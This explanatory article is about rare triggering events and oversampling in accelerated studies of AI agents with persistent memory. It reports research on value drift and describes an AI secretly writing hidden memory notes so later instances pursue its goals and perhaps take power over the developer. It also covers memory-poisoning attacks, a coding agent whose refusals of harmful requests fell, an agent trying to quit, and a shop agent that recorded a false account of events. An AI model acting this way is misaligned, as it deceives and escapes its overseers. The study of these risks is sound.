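# Rare triggering events in accelerated AI-agent studies, and oversampling to restore them

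## Why a short run misses rare events

An accelerated run is a laboratory run that simulates a longer deployment of an AI agent in less time or with fewer sessions, where a session is one task or conversation. Researchers use accelerated runs to find out whether an agent that will work for months keeps its initial values, meaning what it prioritizes and what it refuses to do. Some events occur only once in thousands of sessions, so a run of a few hundred will probably contain none of them. If one such event can permanently change the agent, the run makes the agent look more stable than it is. Researchers can restore the missing events by making them more frequent than they really are and correcting the averages afterwards, or by inserting chosen events by hand. Critics object that either method produces a different agent from the one in deployment.

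### Agents that remember

A language model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, but developers can build an agent around it that has persistent memory. This memory consists of text, records or weight updates that remain available in later sessions. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting corrupted memories, persistent memory is now a standard component of production agents, including coding tools and personal assistants.

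Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide the process into three operations. Formation selects what looks useful for later from a session. Evolution merges it into the existing store, resolving conflicts and dropping what seems worthless. Retrieval brings part of the store back into view when the agent has to act. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, distinguish three things an agent can keep: the raw record of a session, a reflection on that record, such as a critique or correction, and general rules drawn from many similar sessions. They note that a stored reflection is separate from the session that produced it. This matters a lot for rare events, because a support agent that writes "be more lenient with distressed customers" after one awful conversation will read that reflection again months later, without the conversation.

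An agent can change even when nobody retrains its model. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, ran agents with memory through 50 to 200 sessions with the model's weights frozen, and accuracy trended downward as the history grew. However, they measured whether the agents still knew facts, which doesn't show whether their values changed.

Value change means a lasting shift in what an agent prioritises or refuses, seen across tasks and not only in the session that caused it. Suppose the support agent starts granting refunds above its $50 limit. If the limit has dropped out of its memory, the problem is missing knowledge, and refunds should return to normal once someone shows it the limit again. If the agent reads the limit and still grants these refunds to all sorts of customers, its priorities have changed. Zhu and colleagues use this kind of check for facts by giving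 the agent the correct records and seeing which errors remain. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between semantic drift, in which repeated summarising makes stored knowledge inaccurate, and goal drift, in which biases built up in memory make behaviour depart from the original instructions. Goal drift is closer to value change.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2026) found that safety alignment degraded in some agents after they had accumulated memories, and that the wider family of risks it studied appeared even in agents built on top-tier models of the time. The memory result concerns the accumulated memories as a whole, so it doesn't show which sessions caused the degradation.

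### Why researchers shorten the deployment

Running an agent through 10,000 sessions to see how they affect it is expensive, especially when a study needs many runs. In the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built, a timeline of 200 sessions contains about 444,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or about 2,200 per session. At that rate, 10,000 sessions would need 22 million tokens of dialogue, plus the memory that the agent rereads as it goes. One such run is affordable, but Zhu and colleagues needed 400 runs to compare memory systems and models, which would take about nine billion tokens at full length. Their generator also has only enough prepared content for timelines of about 240 sessions.

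The other reason for keeping a run short is that models are retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists a retirement date of 5 August 2026 for the version of Claude Opus 4.1 dated 5 August 2025, after which requests to it fail. A twelve-month study begun on the first date would have ended on the day the model was retired, and the page already lists six newer Opus models. Anthropic counts the loss of access for ongoing and comparative studies among the downsides of retirement.

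A developer can't replace the accelerated run with a test of the agent as it stands on release day. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that safety evaluators usually examine a fixed snapshot, whereas a system that learns in deployment keeps changing after the test. Someone has to predict those changes, and an accelerated run is the cheap way to do it.

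### Triggers

A trigger is an event that can start a value change, though most triggers may well cause no such change. A rare trigger occurs in a very small share of sessions. Its base rate is how often it occurs per session in real deployment.

Unusual demands are the mildest kind of rare triggering event. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent with a note-keeping tool ran a small office shop for about a month, and one employee jokingly asked it to stock a tungsten cube. The request led to a series of orders for specialty metal items, some of which the agent sold at a loss. The agent picked up a business habit rather than new values, but one odd request still influenced weeks of its later work.

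In a crisis, a customer might write halfway through a billing dispute that he is thinking of ending his life. A system can be designed to keep a record of such events. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that later conversations can draw on. OpenAI limits the scope of these notes and how long it keeps them, but a support agent with an ordinary notes file may have no such limits.

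In an adversarial encounter, someone poses as a customer and gets the agent to store a false instruction, which stays in memory until a later session retrieves it. *DriftGuard* lists published attacks of this kind, including some that need only one tool call and others that work through web pages the agent happens to read.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. The rate per session will differ. OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can shift the estimate significantly, much as even an accurate test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

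### The arithmetic

For example, a customer-support agent might handle 10,000 sessions in deployment but only 300 in a laboratory run. The triggering event, a customer in crisis, occurs once in 2,000 sessions.

If the trigger has the same small chance r of occurring in every session, independently of the others, then the chance that n sessions pass without one is (1 − r)^n, which for small r is very nearly exp(−r × n). The chance of at least one trigger is therefore

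1 − exp(−rate × sessions).

For the deployment, rate times sessions is 5, which gives a 99.3% chance of at least one crisis. For the laboratory run it is 0.15, which gives a 13.9% chance, so about six laboratory runs in seven will contain no crisis. Even if crises were twice as common as supposed, the laboratory run's chance would rise only to 25.9%.

Real triggers also tend to cluster. A botched software update brings a wave of desperate customers in one week, and an attacker who succeeds comes back. For the same average rate, clustering makes a short run more likely to contain no triggers, so 13.9% is probably an overestimate of the chance of seeing at least one.

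Doing more short runs restores some of the missing rare events. Twenty short runs use 6,000 sessions, which is still fewer than the full deployment.

| | Deployment | One short run | Twenty short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in total | 10,000 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Expected number of triggers | 5 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one trigger | 99.3% | 13.9% | 95.0% |
| Chance that some single agent meets two or more | 96% | 1% | 19% |
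| Average number of sessions after a trigger | 5,000 | 150 | 150 |

Twenty runs will probably contain about three triggers in total, which is enough to see how the agent behaves during a crisis and for a little while afterwards. But more often than not, the three triggers will fall on three different agents, each with its own short history of memories. The chance that at least one of the twenty runs contains two triggers is only about 19%. If the second crisis matters because the agent has already stored something about the first, the twenty runs will usually contain no example of that effect. Adding more 300-session runs also cannot show what happens thousands of sessions after a trigger. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish a permanent change from one that would have faded by session 3,000, or detect a change that takes that long to build.

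The gap widens when we account for triggers that have no effect. Suppose that one crisis in three has a lasting effect on the agent. (The figure is invented; nobody has measured it.) The deployed agent then has an 81% chance of being lastingly affected, against 4.9% for the agent in one short run.

### What an empty run allows one to conclude

A researcher who sees no crisis in 300 sessions can be 95% confident only that the crisis rate is at most about 1%. This follows from a rule of thumb in medicine that if none of n patients shows an event, one can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper aimed at surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley. The 3 comes from finding the rate r that would produce no events in n patients only 5% of the time. Setting exp(−r × n) equal to 0.05 gives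 r × n = 2.996.

For the support agent, 300 sessions without a triggering event are still consistent with a rate as high as one in 100, twenty times the true rate. Lowering that upper limit to one in 2,000 would take 6,000 sessions without an event.

The same rule applies to whole runs, but the bound is looser because there are fewer runs than sessions. If twenty runs all end with the agent's values intact, value change could still occur in up to about 14% of runs like them (3/20 gives 15% because the approximation is rough for small n). This bound applies only to runs of the same length, 300 sessions, and doesn't limit how often values change in runs of 10,000.

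The rule gives an upper limit, not a best guess, and people confuse the two. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits to be cautious can backfire when the number goes into a further prediction or decision, and that it is better to use all the available information. A company with a year of support logs has plenty. If its researchers ignored the logs and built their next study around one crisis per 100 sessions, because the run with no crises did not rule that rate out, they would expose the agent to crises twenty times as often as its customers do.

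### Number or share

Five crises in 10,000 sessions is a rate of one in 2,000. A full-length run keeps both the count and the rate, but a shortened run can keep only one of them, because fewer sessions at the same rate produce fewer crises on average.

If a 300-session run keeps the true share of crisis sessions, it contains 0.15 crises on average, so it will usually contain none. Keeping the true number of crises puts five in the run, or one every 60 sessions, which is 33 times the base rate. Inserting a single crisis preserves neither the share nor the number, because the agent meets one crisis instead of five, at nearly seven times the true frequency.

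Whether a short run should preserve the number of crises or their share of sessions depends on how the agent changes, which is what is being studied. If each crisis has some fixed chance of producing a bad general rule in memory, the number of crises matters, and packing five of them into 300 sessions loses little. If the make-up of the memory the agent retrieves from matters instead, five crises among 300 records (1.7%) could tilt the agent in a way that five among 10,000 (0.05%) would not. Having 60 ordinary sessions between crises instead of 2,000 also leaves far less time for washout, the fading of an event's effect as ordinary sessions follow it. Importance weights make oversampled results count for less so that averages match the true frequencies, but they don't change what happened within each run.

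Five is an average. By the same arithmetic, anywhere from one to nine crises would be unremarkable in a deployment of this length, so two copies of the support agent could have quite different histories just by chance.

### Rare situations and rare responses

In this field, "rare event" can mean a rare situation that the agent meets, such as the customer in crisis, or a rare response that the agent gives, such as a reply that makes the crisis worse. Confusing the two leads to the wrong experiment. Triggers, as defined above, are situations.

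Anthropic studied about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. Severe user vulnerability, which includes acute crises, appeared in roughly one conversation in 300. Severe potential for "reality distortion", for example when Claude confirms a delusion, appeared in roughly one in 1,300. The vulnerability rate describes the users, but the distortion rate also depends partly on the model, so a better model would lower it even with the same users.

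If a bad response occurs only in a certain situation, its rate per session is the rate of that situation multiplied by the chance of a bad response within it. If the support agent mishandles one crisis in 50, it mishandles one in every 100,000 sessions, and there is a 90% chance that the whole deployment contains no mishandled crises, though it contains about five crises. The agent may respond well in all five but store something after each that changes how it treats everybody else, and a count of bad responses would miss this value change.

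Test scores can be misread in a similar way. OpenAI scored its updated GPT-5 model at 91% compliance with the behaviour it wanted on more than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations. OpenAI says it picked these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in real crises, let alone in ordinary use.

Rare responses and rare situations need different methods. Researchers can measure a rare response by replaying the same crisis a thousand times from the same saved memory and counting the bad replies, but they have to let the agent carry on afterwards to learn how the crisis affects it. Sometimes a strange response has no identifiable trigger. During Project Vend, the shopkeeping agent invented a conversation with a non-existent employee, then spent part of the next day insisting that it was a person who would make deliveries in a blue blazer.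 Anthropic never established what set this off, so researchers couldn't oversample the trigger.

### What researchers disagree about

Whether the missing events matter depends on what causes most of the lasting change in an agent. If a handful of unusual sessions cause it, an accelerated run without them is nearly worthless as a forecast. If the change mostly builds up over ordinary sessions, leaving out the rare ones does little harm to the forecast, and the effort should go into making the ordinary sessions realistic. The answer depends partly on whether a single event can change an agent permanently, and on whether a fifth crisis has any effect beyond that of the first four.

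Researchers can restore the missing events by oversampling, if they want averages that match real use, or by inserting chosen events, if they mostly want to know what a given event does. The objection to both methods is that an agent that has been through five crises in 300 sessions has a different memory from any agent in the field, and that no later correction can undo this. Another doubt is that a model that recognises a staged crisis as a test may not store the lesson it would have learned from a real one.

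## The view that a few unusual events cause most lasting change

Suppose the support agent's values shift during its 10,000 sessions. Most of those sessions may have had nothing to do with the shift. The agent answered questions about invoices, stored a few useful notes and stayed much as it was, until in one odd session it stored something in memory that every later session read. On this view the odd session can be undramatic, as long as it is rare and the agent stores the result.

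### How a rare disposition becomes common

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the fullest version of the argument in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025). He describes how a disposition could pass from one instance of an AI (one running copy) to later ones through long-term memory.

Mallen's example starts with an AI that, in some contexts, dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. This usually has little effect. The AI might, for example, replace some filler text in its inputs with something more pleasant. Occasionally, however, it writes a prominent note in a memory bank that humans can't read, so that later instances will care more about AI welfare. It does this secretly because it expects the developer to object to the cost. Later instances read the note, and their concern could eventually grow strong enough to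 motivate them to take power over the developer, for instance by tampering with future models' training data. Mallen grants that the AI's motives might be justifiable here, but the same mechanism would work equally well for worse motives.

Most notes don't spread like this. Mallen's explanation is that values differ in whether they give an AI a reason to pass them on. An instance of the support agent that wants only to calm its current customer has no reason to leave its successors a note, but one that wants the company to treat distressed customers more generously from now on does. Over thousands of sessions, the memory bank will tend to collect wishes about the future rather than about the current conversation. Mallen worries about this filter because it favours long-term, influence-seeking values, many of which he thinks are dangerous.

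A rough calculation with invented rates shows how far memory could amplify a rare disposition. Suppose the support agent writes such a note in one session in 10,000, and every later session reads and acts on it. Without memory, the disposition would show up in about one session of the whole deployment. With memory, there is a 63% chance that the agent writes the note at some point and, averaged over all deployments, 37% of sessions come after it. Even if only one later session in ten acts on the note, the disposition appears in 3.7% of sessions, roughly 370 times its original rate. A 300-session laboratory run has a 3% chance of containing the note.

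The same mechanism complicates audits before release. An audit may find nothing because the AI seldom or never shows the disposition then. Researchers could try to skip ahead by filling a memory bank with as many invented entries as the agent will have after a year. Mallen objects that this would match the size of a real memory bank but not its history. A real agent wrote its 5,000th entry after reading some of the earlier ones, and the entries that remain are those that happened to survive months of use. Reproducing that history would take something like the deployment itself, which is far larger than any audit budget. An accelerated run does better than an invented memory bank because its agent does read its own earlier entries, but its chain of entries is only 300 sessions long.

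Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" when he published the argument in May 2025. He knew of no clear concrete example, and he couldn't say whether values would spread through a memory bank, shared files and chat channels, or repeated retraining on recent work. In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), he cited one case. For a period, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X, and Mallen reads this as a chance trait spreading through the internet during deployment. Everybody could see that trait, so the case is quite different from a hidden goal in one agent's notes. He still thought dangerous spread was quite unlikely with the models of the time, because they were unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning. More recently, in a laboratory test reported in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues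 (2026) found that some goals written to memory by a deliberately misaligned agent still steered later agents after 100 unrelated sessions, while others faded.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Mallen's 2025 post expected selection among text memories to be weaker and more benign than selection in reinforcement learning. If that is right, a model that came out of training not seeking power is less likely to start because of its text memories. Mallen's 2026 post partly answers this. A goal that first appears in deployment avoids most of the auditing and training that would have caught it earlier, so even weak selection might be enough for it to spread. The disagreement is about whether a goal spreads because something strongly favours it or because nothing removes it, and nobody has measured either in a real deployment.

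Mallen claimed in 2026 that spread during deployment is the most plausible near-term route to an AI that is consistently hostile to its overseers. He doesn't claim that rare events cause most lasting change of every kind. He also allows that some versions of this spread would result from many changes to memory building up, so his view doesn't fully contradict the idea that the effects of experience accumulate.

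Oversampling is also difficult in practice because the process begins with a rare response, the agent's decision to write the note. Researchers can't oversample that decision directly, only situations that make it more likely. Mallen suggests using an unusually ambitious real-world task. But he also suspects that an AI might consider ambitious strategies only once it clearly has real resources and real freedom to act, which would be hard to provide in a laboratory.

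### Occasions for rethinking goals

Subramani, Arike and colleagues give a more detailed list of possible triggers in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts about agents that keep learning after release. In the third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, they expect some value change to come from agents reflecting on their own goals.

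An agent with many loosely related values may come to treat them as special cases of a simpler, broader value. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematization, and his main example is utilitarianism. People who start with ordinary moral intuitions come to care mainly about maximising welfare, and then treat many of those intuitions as special cases of that goal. The result can be admirable, such as wider concern for animals, or atrocious, such as mass murder to end suffering.

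The most familiar trigger for such reflection is conflict between goals. A model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where it can't be all three, and it may resolve them by ranking one goal above the others. Unfamiliar situations can also prompt reflection when human preferences give no clear guidance, because the agent then has to reason about what people would want. Developers may also encourage reflection deliberately. Subramani and colleagues cite Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in which the company says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.

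The strangest of these events is a change in world view. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He reasoned that no sharp boundary then separates one's future self from other people, so it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about theirs. An AI that values conscious welfare might similarly conclude that consciousness, as people usually imagine it, doesn't exist. It could then keep valuing the intuitive idea, value something else, or decide that nothing has value.

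Only some of these occasions are rare. The support agent probably has to weigh kindness against company policy every day, but it will meet about five customers in crisis during the whole deployment and may never change its world view. If everyday conflicts are enough to start the process, a short run will contain plenty of them.

Seth Herd, who co-wrote the sequence, had earlier described how even a dull task could lead an agent to question its goals. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), he imagines an agent that has finished sorting product reviews and asks itself why it was doing that. It answers that it was evaluating a product, and when it asks why again, it answers that the user requested it. Usually it will stop there and hand over the results, but it might go on to ask why it follows users' requests at all. Herd thinks it unreasonable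 to assume that the agent will always stop at the same point. Nothing unusual happens outside the agent in his example, so there is no special kind of session for a researcher to add.

An agent with persistent memory can save what it concludes from such reflection, and if several instances share that memory, they all inherit the conclusion. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Herd explains how a single stored belief could cause lasting change. Most of what an agent learns only helps it pursue its goals, but some beliefs change what those goals apply to. For example, a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. Similarly, an agent that stores the conclusion that some AIs count as "people" would start applying its existing rules about harming and deceiving people to those AIs.

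Herd also suggests that such conclusions could become difficult to change. An agent with several open-ended goals may notice that they compete for its time and that a later version of itself could drop some of them. It then has a reason to rank its goals and to prevent its future self from changing that ranking. This could preserve good values as well as bad ones, since one conclusion on Herd's list is that the agent's goal is simply to follow instructions.

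This view rests almost entirely on argument. Herd wrote in September 2025 that he had found no experiments that directly studied how reasoning about goals affects a model. In *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, Subramani and colleagues take seriously the possibility that agents will reflect only on strategy and leave their top-level goals alone. They also accept that an agent might examine its goals and keep them because training gave it good ones.

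The kind of memory also matters. Subramani and colleagues think the risks are much more severe when an agent's updates are unlimited and unreadable than when they are limited and legible. Mallen points out that developers can almost always reset an AI to its initial state, so they can undo a bad entry in a plain notes file once somebody finds it.

### Six months of radio

A vivid case outside the laboratory comes from *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026). Andon Labs, the company that ran Project Vend with Anthropic, gave four AI agents a radio station and $20 each. It instructed each agent to develop its own radio personality and turn a profit, and added in the prompt that, as far as the agent knew, it would broadcast forever. The agents bought songs, planned their schedules, took calls from listeners, replied to posts on X, tracked their finances and searched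 the web for news. They had been running for half a year when Andon Labs published its account in May 2026.

DJ Claude, the agent on one station, became preoccupied with a shooting by US immigration officers in Minneapolis in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, it named the victim on air, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. It also took an interest in labour unions, strikes and work-life balance, began to question its own working conditions, and eventually tried to quit. In a long broadcast on 4 March, more than a month after the shooting, it told listeners that the system was "designed to keep me performing" and directed them to real immigration justice organisations.

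This looks more like a value change than the tungsten cubes did. The preoccupation lasted for weeks and affected what the agent talked about, what it bought and whether it was willing to keep working. It is less clear how much of this the shooting caused, because frequent political talk was not unique to DJ Claude. The station run by GPT averaged 1.3 mentions of real political entities a day and never had more than 11 in a day, while each of the other three stations passed 100 on several days.

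Accounts differ on which model was running the station. Andon Labs' description of the setup and Ducrocq (2026), *4 AI Models Ran Their Own Radio Stations*, both name Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder names Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model that turned activist and says that Opus 4.7 has run the station since April, apparently with more stable results. Andon Labs was probably listing the models in use when it wrote, since it gives dates for three successive versions at the Gemini station. If so, the activist was Haiku 4.5, and the calmer period began with a new model. Nobody can tell whether Haiku 4.5 would have calmed down after enough ordinary broadcasting.

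News of the shooting wasn't confined to a single session either. DJ Claude could search for news whenever it liked, so an early interest in the story could lead it to any amount of further coverage. Andon Labs was also sending automated messages encouraging it to keep the station going, and reports that DJ Claude treated them as coming from an authority and grew defiant. Those messages may have contributed more to its attempt to quit than the news did.

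Andon Labs calls the fixation on this particular event "probably arbitrary" and thinks that a different news cycle would likely have produced the same radicalisation around another cause. If so, the case supports the idea that one event can shape an agent's behaviour for weeks, but not that the event has to be rare. The chance of radicalisation would then depend on how often any suitable event occurs. Suppose that there are a hundred suitable news stories and that each turns up in one session in 10,000. The agent then meets one of them every 100 sessions on average, and a 300-session run has a 95% chance of including at least one. Researchers could probably learn from such a run that the agent is easily radicalised, but they couldn't predict which cause it would take up in deployment.

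The other stations suggest that the model mattered at least as much as the news. All four agents had the same starting prompt and could search for the same stories, yet DJ GPT stayed politically reserved throughout. DJ Gemini changed greatly with no comparable event to explain it. Its catchphrase, "Stay in the manifest", first appeared on 6 January, reached 80 uses a day by 10 January and 229 by 14 January, and then appeared in 99% of its broadcasts for 84 days. The catchphrase was a harmless slogan rather than a value, and Andon Labs had replaced the underlying model three weeks before it appeared. Still, its rise from no use to nearly constant use in eight days fits the pattern Mallen describes.

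The choice of event also made less difference than one might expect in an experiment with role-playing agents. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 11 models 100 personas to play. Each persona filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire before and after reflecting on a major life event, such as divorce or unemployment. Traits shifted about as often when psychologists lack clear evidence that the event changes that trait in people as when they have it. In a follow-up with eight models, the shifts were 1.6 to 9 times as large as those from repeating the questionnaire alone.

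The shifts, however, correlated only weakly (at most 0.105) with changes in the personas' choices in concrete scenarios. Between 63% and 85% of the clear shifts kept the same direction when retested, but the retest came only three turns of unrelated dialogue later. The questionnaires also measured characters that the models were playing, so the result doesn't show that one event changes what an agent itself will do or refuse. DJ Claude's spending is better evidence about conduct, but Andon Labs didn't run a second DJ Claude without the news for comparison.

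### A crisis that passed

Claudius, the shopkeeping agent in Project Vend, had a stranger episode than DJ Claude's but recovered within about a day. Between 31 March and 1 April 2025, it invented an Andon Labs employee and mistook itself for a person. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to look for other restocking services. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home. When Anthropic staff objected the next morning, it tried to send a series of emails to the company's security team.

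Claudius then worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes describe a meeting in which Anthropic security told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a real person. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave this explanation to baffled employees and went back to running the shop.

This episode had both things Mallen's argument requires, a rare event and a memory to record it in, but Anthropic reported no lasting effect. This may be partly because of what Claudius wrote in its note. The note was false, but any later session that read it would have believed that the confusion was a prank and was over. If Claudius had instead written that Andon Labs employees lie about who works there, it might have distrusted its supplier for the rest of the month. Nobody tested this, and Anthropic says it isn't clear how Claudius recovered. But the example suggests that the lesson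 an agent draws from an event could matter more than how extreme the event was.

Anthropic didn't report a change in Claudius after the episode, but that is weak evidence that there was none. Anthropic describes no test of what Claudius would prioritise or refuse before and after the episode, and the whole run lasted only about a month. The shop's second phase can't show whether the episode changed Claudius, because Anthropic ran it with newer models, new instructions and better tools. People might not have noticed if Claudius had become slightly more suspicious of its suppliers after 1 April.

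### Evidence from people

There is some evidence that a shock can influence people's choices for decades. Malmendier and Nagel's *Depression Babies* (2009) examined the common belief that people who lived through the Great Depression avoided shares ever afterwards. The published version, which uses American household surveys from 1960 to 2007, found that people who had experienced low stock returns over their lives were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. Those who did own shares put a smaller part of their liquid assets into them. Recent returns had the stronger effect, but returns early in life still had a significant influence several decades later. The study gave each household a weighted average of the returns it had lived through (National Bureau of Economic Research, *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking*, 2009), which a long run of mediocre years can lower,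 as a crash does. The study is therefore better evidence that the effects of experience last than that a single event is enough to cause them.

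## The view that ordinary experience does most of the work

The opposing view is that an agent changes gradually, mostly through its ordinary sessions. For example, a support agent settles a billing dispute with a small credit, the customer leaves happy, and the agent makes a note of it. No single note matters much, but after 10,000 sessions the agent gives credits to almost everybody. If agents change this way, researchers should draw sessions at their real frequencies, because oversampling crises will make the forecast worse.

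### Five crises against 9,995 other sessions

The support agent's deployment contains about five crises and 9,995 ordinary sessions. For the crises to cause half of the total change, each would have to change the agent about 2,000 times as much as an average ordinary session does.

If a crisis moves the agent 100 times as far as an ordinary session (another invented figure), the five crises cause about 5% of the change in deployment. If a researcher puts five crises into a 300-session run, the crises cause 63% of the change in that run. A 300-session run with no crises, scaled up to 10,000 sessions, would come within 5% of the actual total change in deployment.

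This view holds only if something in everyday work, such as how the agent rewrites its memory or what it gets rewarded for, pushes the agent in roughly the same direction each session. If each session pushes it in a random direction, most of the pushes cancel out, and 10,000 steps of one unit typically leave the agent only about 100 units from where it started. Five crises that all push the same way would add 500 units.

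Research on human personality fits the view fairly well. Bühler, Orth and colleagues (2023), in *Life Events and Personality Change*, pooled 44 studies of 121,187 people who had gone through events such as marriage, divorce or unemployment. Average effects ranged from 0.00 to 0.34 standard deviations, and the largest was a rise in life satisfaction after starting a relationship. A first job raised conscientiousness by 0.28, based on only 612 people, and neither widowhood nor retirement had a reliable effect. Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and personality trait change*, analysed seven long-running surveys of 196,256 people. Where they found a change in one of the five main personality traits, it averaged 0.05 standard deviations, and events explained about 0.04% of the variation in how people's traits changed. They also describe a theory that events change personality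 by changing daily behaviour for a long time, as when a new job makes people more conscientious by requiring them to be punctual every morning. Small averages can hide large changes in some people. Oeltjen and Kandler (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, found that the effects depended on age, gender, how people perceived the event and whether it happened again.

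### Refusals lost while fixing bugs

The clearest result of this kind for AI agents comes from Shao and colleagues. They had a coding agent work through a standard set of software bugs three times, writing down strategies as it went. They then gave the agent those strategies and asked it for harmful code. It had refused 99.4% of such requests before the bug fixing but refused only 54.4% afterwards, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nothing in the agent's history resembled a crisis or an attack, and nobody had retrained the model.

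This is close to value change, because the agent learned from one kind of task and changed what it refused in another. However, the agent in the "before" test had no memory, so part of the drop may come from having a long block of coding advice in its context, whatever its content. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought refusals back up to 66.9%.

Shao and colleagues also had two small models invent coding problems and train for 200 steps on their own attempts to solve them, testing the models with harmful requests every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, and they report that such declines occur even when the training data contains nothing overtly harmful. Researchers can detect a steady decline like this in a short run of ordinary sessions.

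Other researchers have studied routine use of agents with memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes a coding assistant that handles configurations and services for weeks, until working close to passwords seems normal and its growing memory dilutes the cues that would have led it to hide them. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) examines whether harmless-looking daily chats can gradually shift an agent's security habits away from what its user wants. A survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), cites EvoBreak, a study in which individually harmless experiences became harmful when an agent used them together. If the harm comes from such a combination, researchers have no single triggering session to oversample.

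### Memory that wears out

AgingBench, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, attributes the decline of an agent's memory to four mechanisms. Two get worse as the agent's history grows, and two follow from a particular change in the world or in the agent.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Summarising and rewriting drop details that the agent needs later | Accumulation |
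| Interference | Similar memories crowd out the right one | Accumulation |
| Revision | The agent uses a fact that has since changed | Events |
| Maintenance | Replacing the model or clearing out the memory removes knowledge | Events |

Both kinds of failure appeared within 50 sessions. With GPT-4o-mini, an agent that kept a running summary lost 88% of the facts. An agent that stored every conversation in full lost none, but its accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points as similar entries piled up. It rarely declined to answer, and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. In one event-driven failure, a memory system gave outdated answers for 87% of the facts that had changed.

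The events in "event-driven" revision are mostly common ones, such as a user changing a budget or giving up a diet. Replacing the model is less common. Its effect ranged from almost nothing in memories that store and search records to a further loss of 64% of stored facts in one memory that rewrites itself. But developers usually know when they will replace a model, so researchers can plan for that event instead of waiting for it to appear in a sample.

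All of these results measure reliability, not values.

Repeated rewriting can also make a memory less useful, even when every experience behind it was useful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 abstract puzzles that it could already solve. The model drew lessons from the correct solutions and updated its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. It still solved all of them when it drew its lessons from the whole set at once, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline.

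Newer models that managed their own memory showed a milder version of the same pattern. Over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 went from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58% and ended at 48%.

These are tests of ability, but one cause that Zhang and colleagues identify could easily affect values too. When a model turns an experience into a general lesson, it can drop the conditions under which the lesson applies. "Be more lenient with distressed customers" might become "be more lenient with customers" after a few rewrites. The rewriting would do the same damage whether the original session was a rare crisis or a routine complaint.

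The rise and fall is a problem for the simple scaling above. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test environments, memory helped most at around step 20 and then became steadily less useful up to step 100. A short run with a perfectly representative mix of sessions could stop near the peak, and researchers extrapolating from it would predict that the agent will keep improving.

### Borrowed preferences and habits

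A memory that has lost its context can change what an agent does as well as what it knows. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's personal preferences leak into unrelated professional work. In one scenario, the agent has to decide how thoroughly to check the data before merging a large product catalogue, and its memory records that the user skims novels, which is no reason to choose a quick check.

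Dabas and colleagues built 105 such scenarios, covering seven professional fields and five traits such as impatience and thrift, and ran eight models on them. Each model did every task with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that reflected one of the traits. They measured how often critical settings moved to a worse value than the model had chosen without memories. The rate was between 0.38 and 0.83 with trait memories, depending on the model, and between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories. The problem persisted with three widely used memory systems, which often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general instruction.

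These choices trade speed or cost against caution, so they are closer to values than forgotten facts are. They are still weak evidence for gradual accumulation. The researchers refined each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible, so the rates describe worst cases, not ordinary use. They also found that a small share of biased memories could produce nearly the full effect, so one impatient remark might cause almost as much drift as fifty. That supports the idea that a few sessions matter, but these sessions are mundane and a short run would contain plenty of them.

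An agent can also pick up a habit from another agent's record. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated investment fund. The models were told to maximise profit, but market news and stakeholder messages pushed them to favour low emissions instead. The newer models held to the profit goal for 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini and could see its history, several drifted too.

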